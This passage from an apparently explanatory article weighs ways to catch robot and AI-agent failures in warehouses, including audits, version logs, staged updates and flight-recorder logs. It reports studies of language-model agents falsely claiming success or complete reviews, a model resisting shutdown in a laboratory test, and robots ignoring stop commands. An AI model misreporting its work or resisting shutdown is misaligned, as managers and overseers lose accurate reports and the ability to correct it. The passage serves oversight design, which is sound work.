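| Same wrong action across a fleet | Many matching errors, if the robots detect them | Many wrong items or places at the next scan | Similar scenes at many stations | A cluster, if someone links the cases | Inferred for foundation models; observed for an ordinary software change on one vehicle | Return some robots to the old version |
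| Delayed or ignored correction | Movement after the command, if someone logs both | Items that move after the order to stop | Robot visibly carries on | Only if someone is hurt | Laboratory | Check whether the command arrived, the output changed and the motors responded |

### The skeptics' case

Many engineers would consider half of this table a distraction. A policy that picks one item in a few seconds has no long-term aims to protect by misreporting its work or resisting a pause. The VLA in the Siemens trial couldn't remember what it had just done. Most deaths and injuries caused by robots have come from ordinary hazards, such as a machine that still had power during maintenance. Spending money on lockout procedures and better sensors would therefore prevent more injuries than spending it on looking for deceptive robot arms.

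Alarming laboratory results may also have simple explanations. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting shutdown once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority.

False reports are also easier to detect in a warehouse because the goods are physical. If an arm reports an item as stowed when it isn't there, a picker or an inventory count will eventually find the empty space. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides some evidence from simulated customer service that such checks may reduce false reports. Among the tasks that language-model agents failed, they falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of cases when only the agent could act on the system. In telephone support, where a simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. The kinds of task also differed, so the check may not explain the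 whole gap.

Inventory counts miss some problems even with today's picking and sorting arms. They show that an item is missing but not which robot or model version lost it, and they don't show that a box was crushed. The skeptics are still largely right about these arms, because nothing in the evidence suggests that they pursue hidden aims, and ordinary safety work should come first.

The argument is weaker when a language model assigns the work. Such a model handles whole shifts instead of single picks, keeps notes about earlier jobs, and writes the summary that a manager reads. It can mislead people without having hidden aims. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, and nothing prevented the models from finishing. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent did not open every file, even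 though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening one. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files.

Many warehouse jobs are more like these reviews than like stowing. If a manager asks the model to have robots inspect every aisle for damaged racks, the robots could skip four aisles and the model could still report a complete inspection. Inventory counts would not reveal the omission because the inventory would still be correct. The consequences could be serious, since Smyth and colleagues found that agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

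Dividing the work among several models isn't a reliable solution. In the experiment, agents that had to delegate parts of the review to other agents opened more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. A warehouse would need a record from outside the models, such as the robots' measured positions in each aisle.

### Remedies by evidence and cost

An operator with a small budget should start by logging model versions, which costs almost nothing. Each entry needs only the robot's serial number, the time and the version, plus the prompt if a language model controls the robot. Without this log, nobody can compare versions after a shared failure or detect slow drift, though no trial has measured how many failures it would help to solve.

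Random human audits have the best evidence for finding behaviors that the records miss. Human annotators found damage and misplaced items that the automatic labels for Amazon's stowing robot did not cover. The number of checks needed depends on how rare the behavior is. If people check a random 1,000 of a fleet's million daily actions, a fault that affects one action in 1,000 will probably appear in the sample within three days. A fault that affects 3 in 100,000 could take about 100 days. At one minute per check, 1,000 checks take almost 17 hours of work a day.

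Software can direct some of this effort, but it can't yet replace the auditors. In *FailBench* (2026), the best of thirteen models that judged robot success from recordings reached a balanced accuracy of only 77%. Advani found that language models were poor at detecting false success in other agents' records, with a ranking accuracy of at most 65% in customer service. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached 83% on tasks it had not seen in training. When both methods flagged the same number of cases, the simple classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best language model. Auditors should still check some cases at random, because the flagged cases don't show what the software misses.

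Staged updates limit the damage from a shared fault. If an operator installs a new version on 10 of 1,000 robots, at most 10 can make the new error. If those robots are arms that each make 1,000 picks a day, the operator could also detect a rise in the defect rate from 5% to 6% within about a day. Staged updates are much less useful against rare triggers, because a one-week trial has only a 0.7% chance of including a trigger that occurs on one day in 1,000. Staging also delays useful repairs, and staff have to support two versions at once.

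Flight-recorder-style logs require more resources because they include images. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes that every robot continuously record its sensor inputs, motor outputs and internal status. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft open standard that covers accidents and near misses. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later trial, a staged accident with a volunteer in a wearable robot, in which volunteer investigators combined the recorded data with witness interviews. The trial didn't test whether recorders prevent accidents or reveal false reports.

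Aircraft recorders typically keep the last 17 to 25 hours of data and overwrite the rest. That works for crashes because people notice them immediately, but a false stow may go unnoticed for weeks. Storing everything for that long would be expensive. If each robot has three cameras that each take ten 50-kilobyte images a second, 1,000 robots would produce about 108 terabytes over a 20-hour day. Keeping one image from before and one from after each of a million daily actions would take only 100 gigabytes. An operator could keep those pairs for months, along with the chosen actions and model versions, and save full video only around stops, errors and interventions.

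Shared near-miss reports have the least direct evidence because no warehouse study has measured their effect, but they could help most with rare faults. If a trigger occurs on average once in 1,000 days at each warehouse, the first case would take almost three years on average to appear at a single site, but only about 20 days to appear across fifty sites that pooled their reports, provided that the trigger occurs independently at each site. The main difficulties are agreeing on common definitions, removing details about workers and customers, and persuading competitors to take part. A robot manufacturer could avoid some of these problems by collecting reports from its own customers, though it would then be judging its own product.
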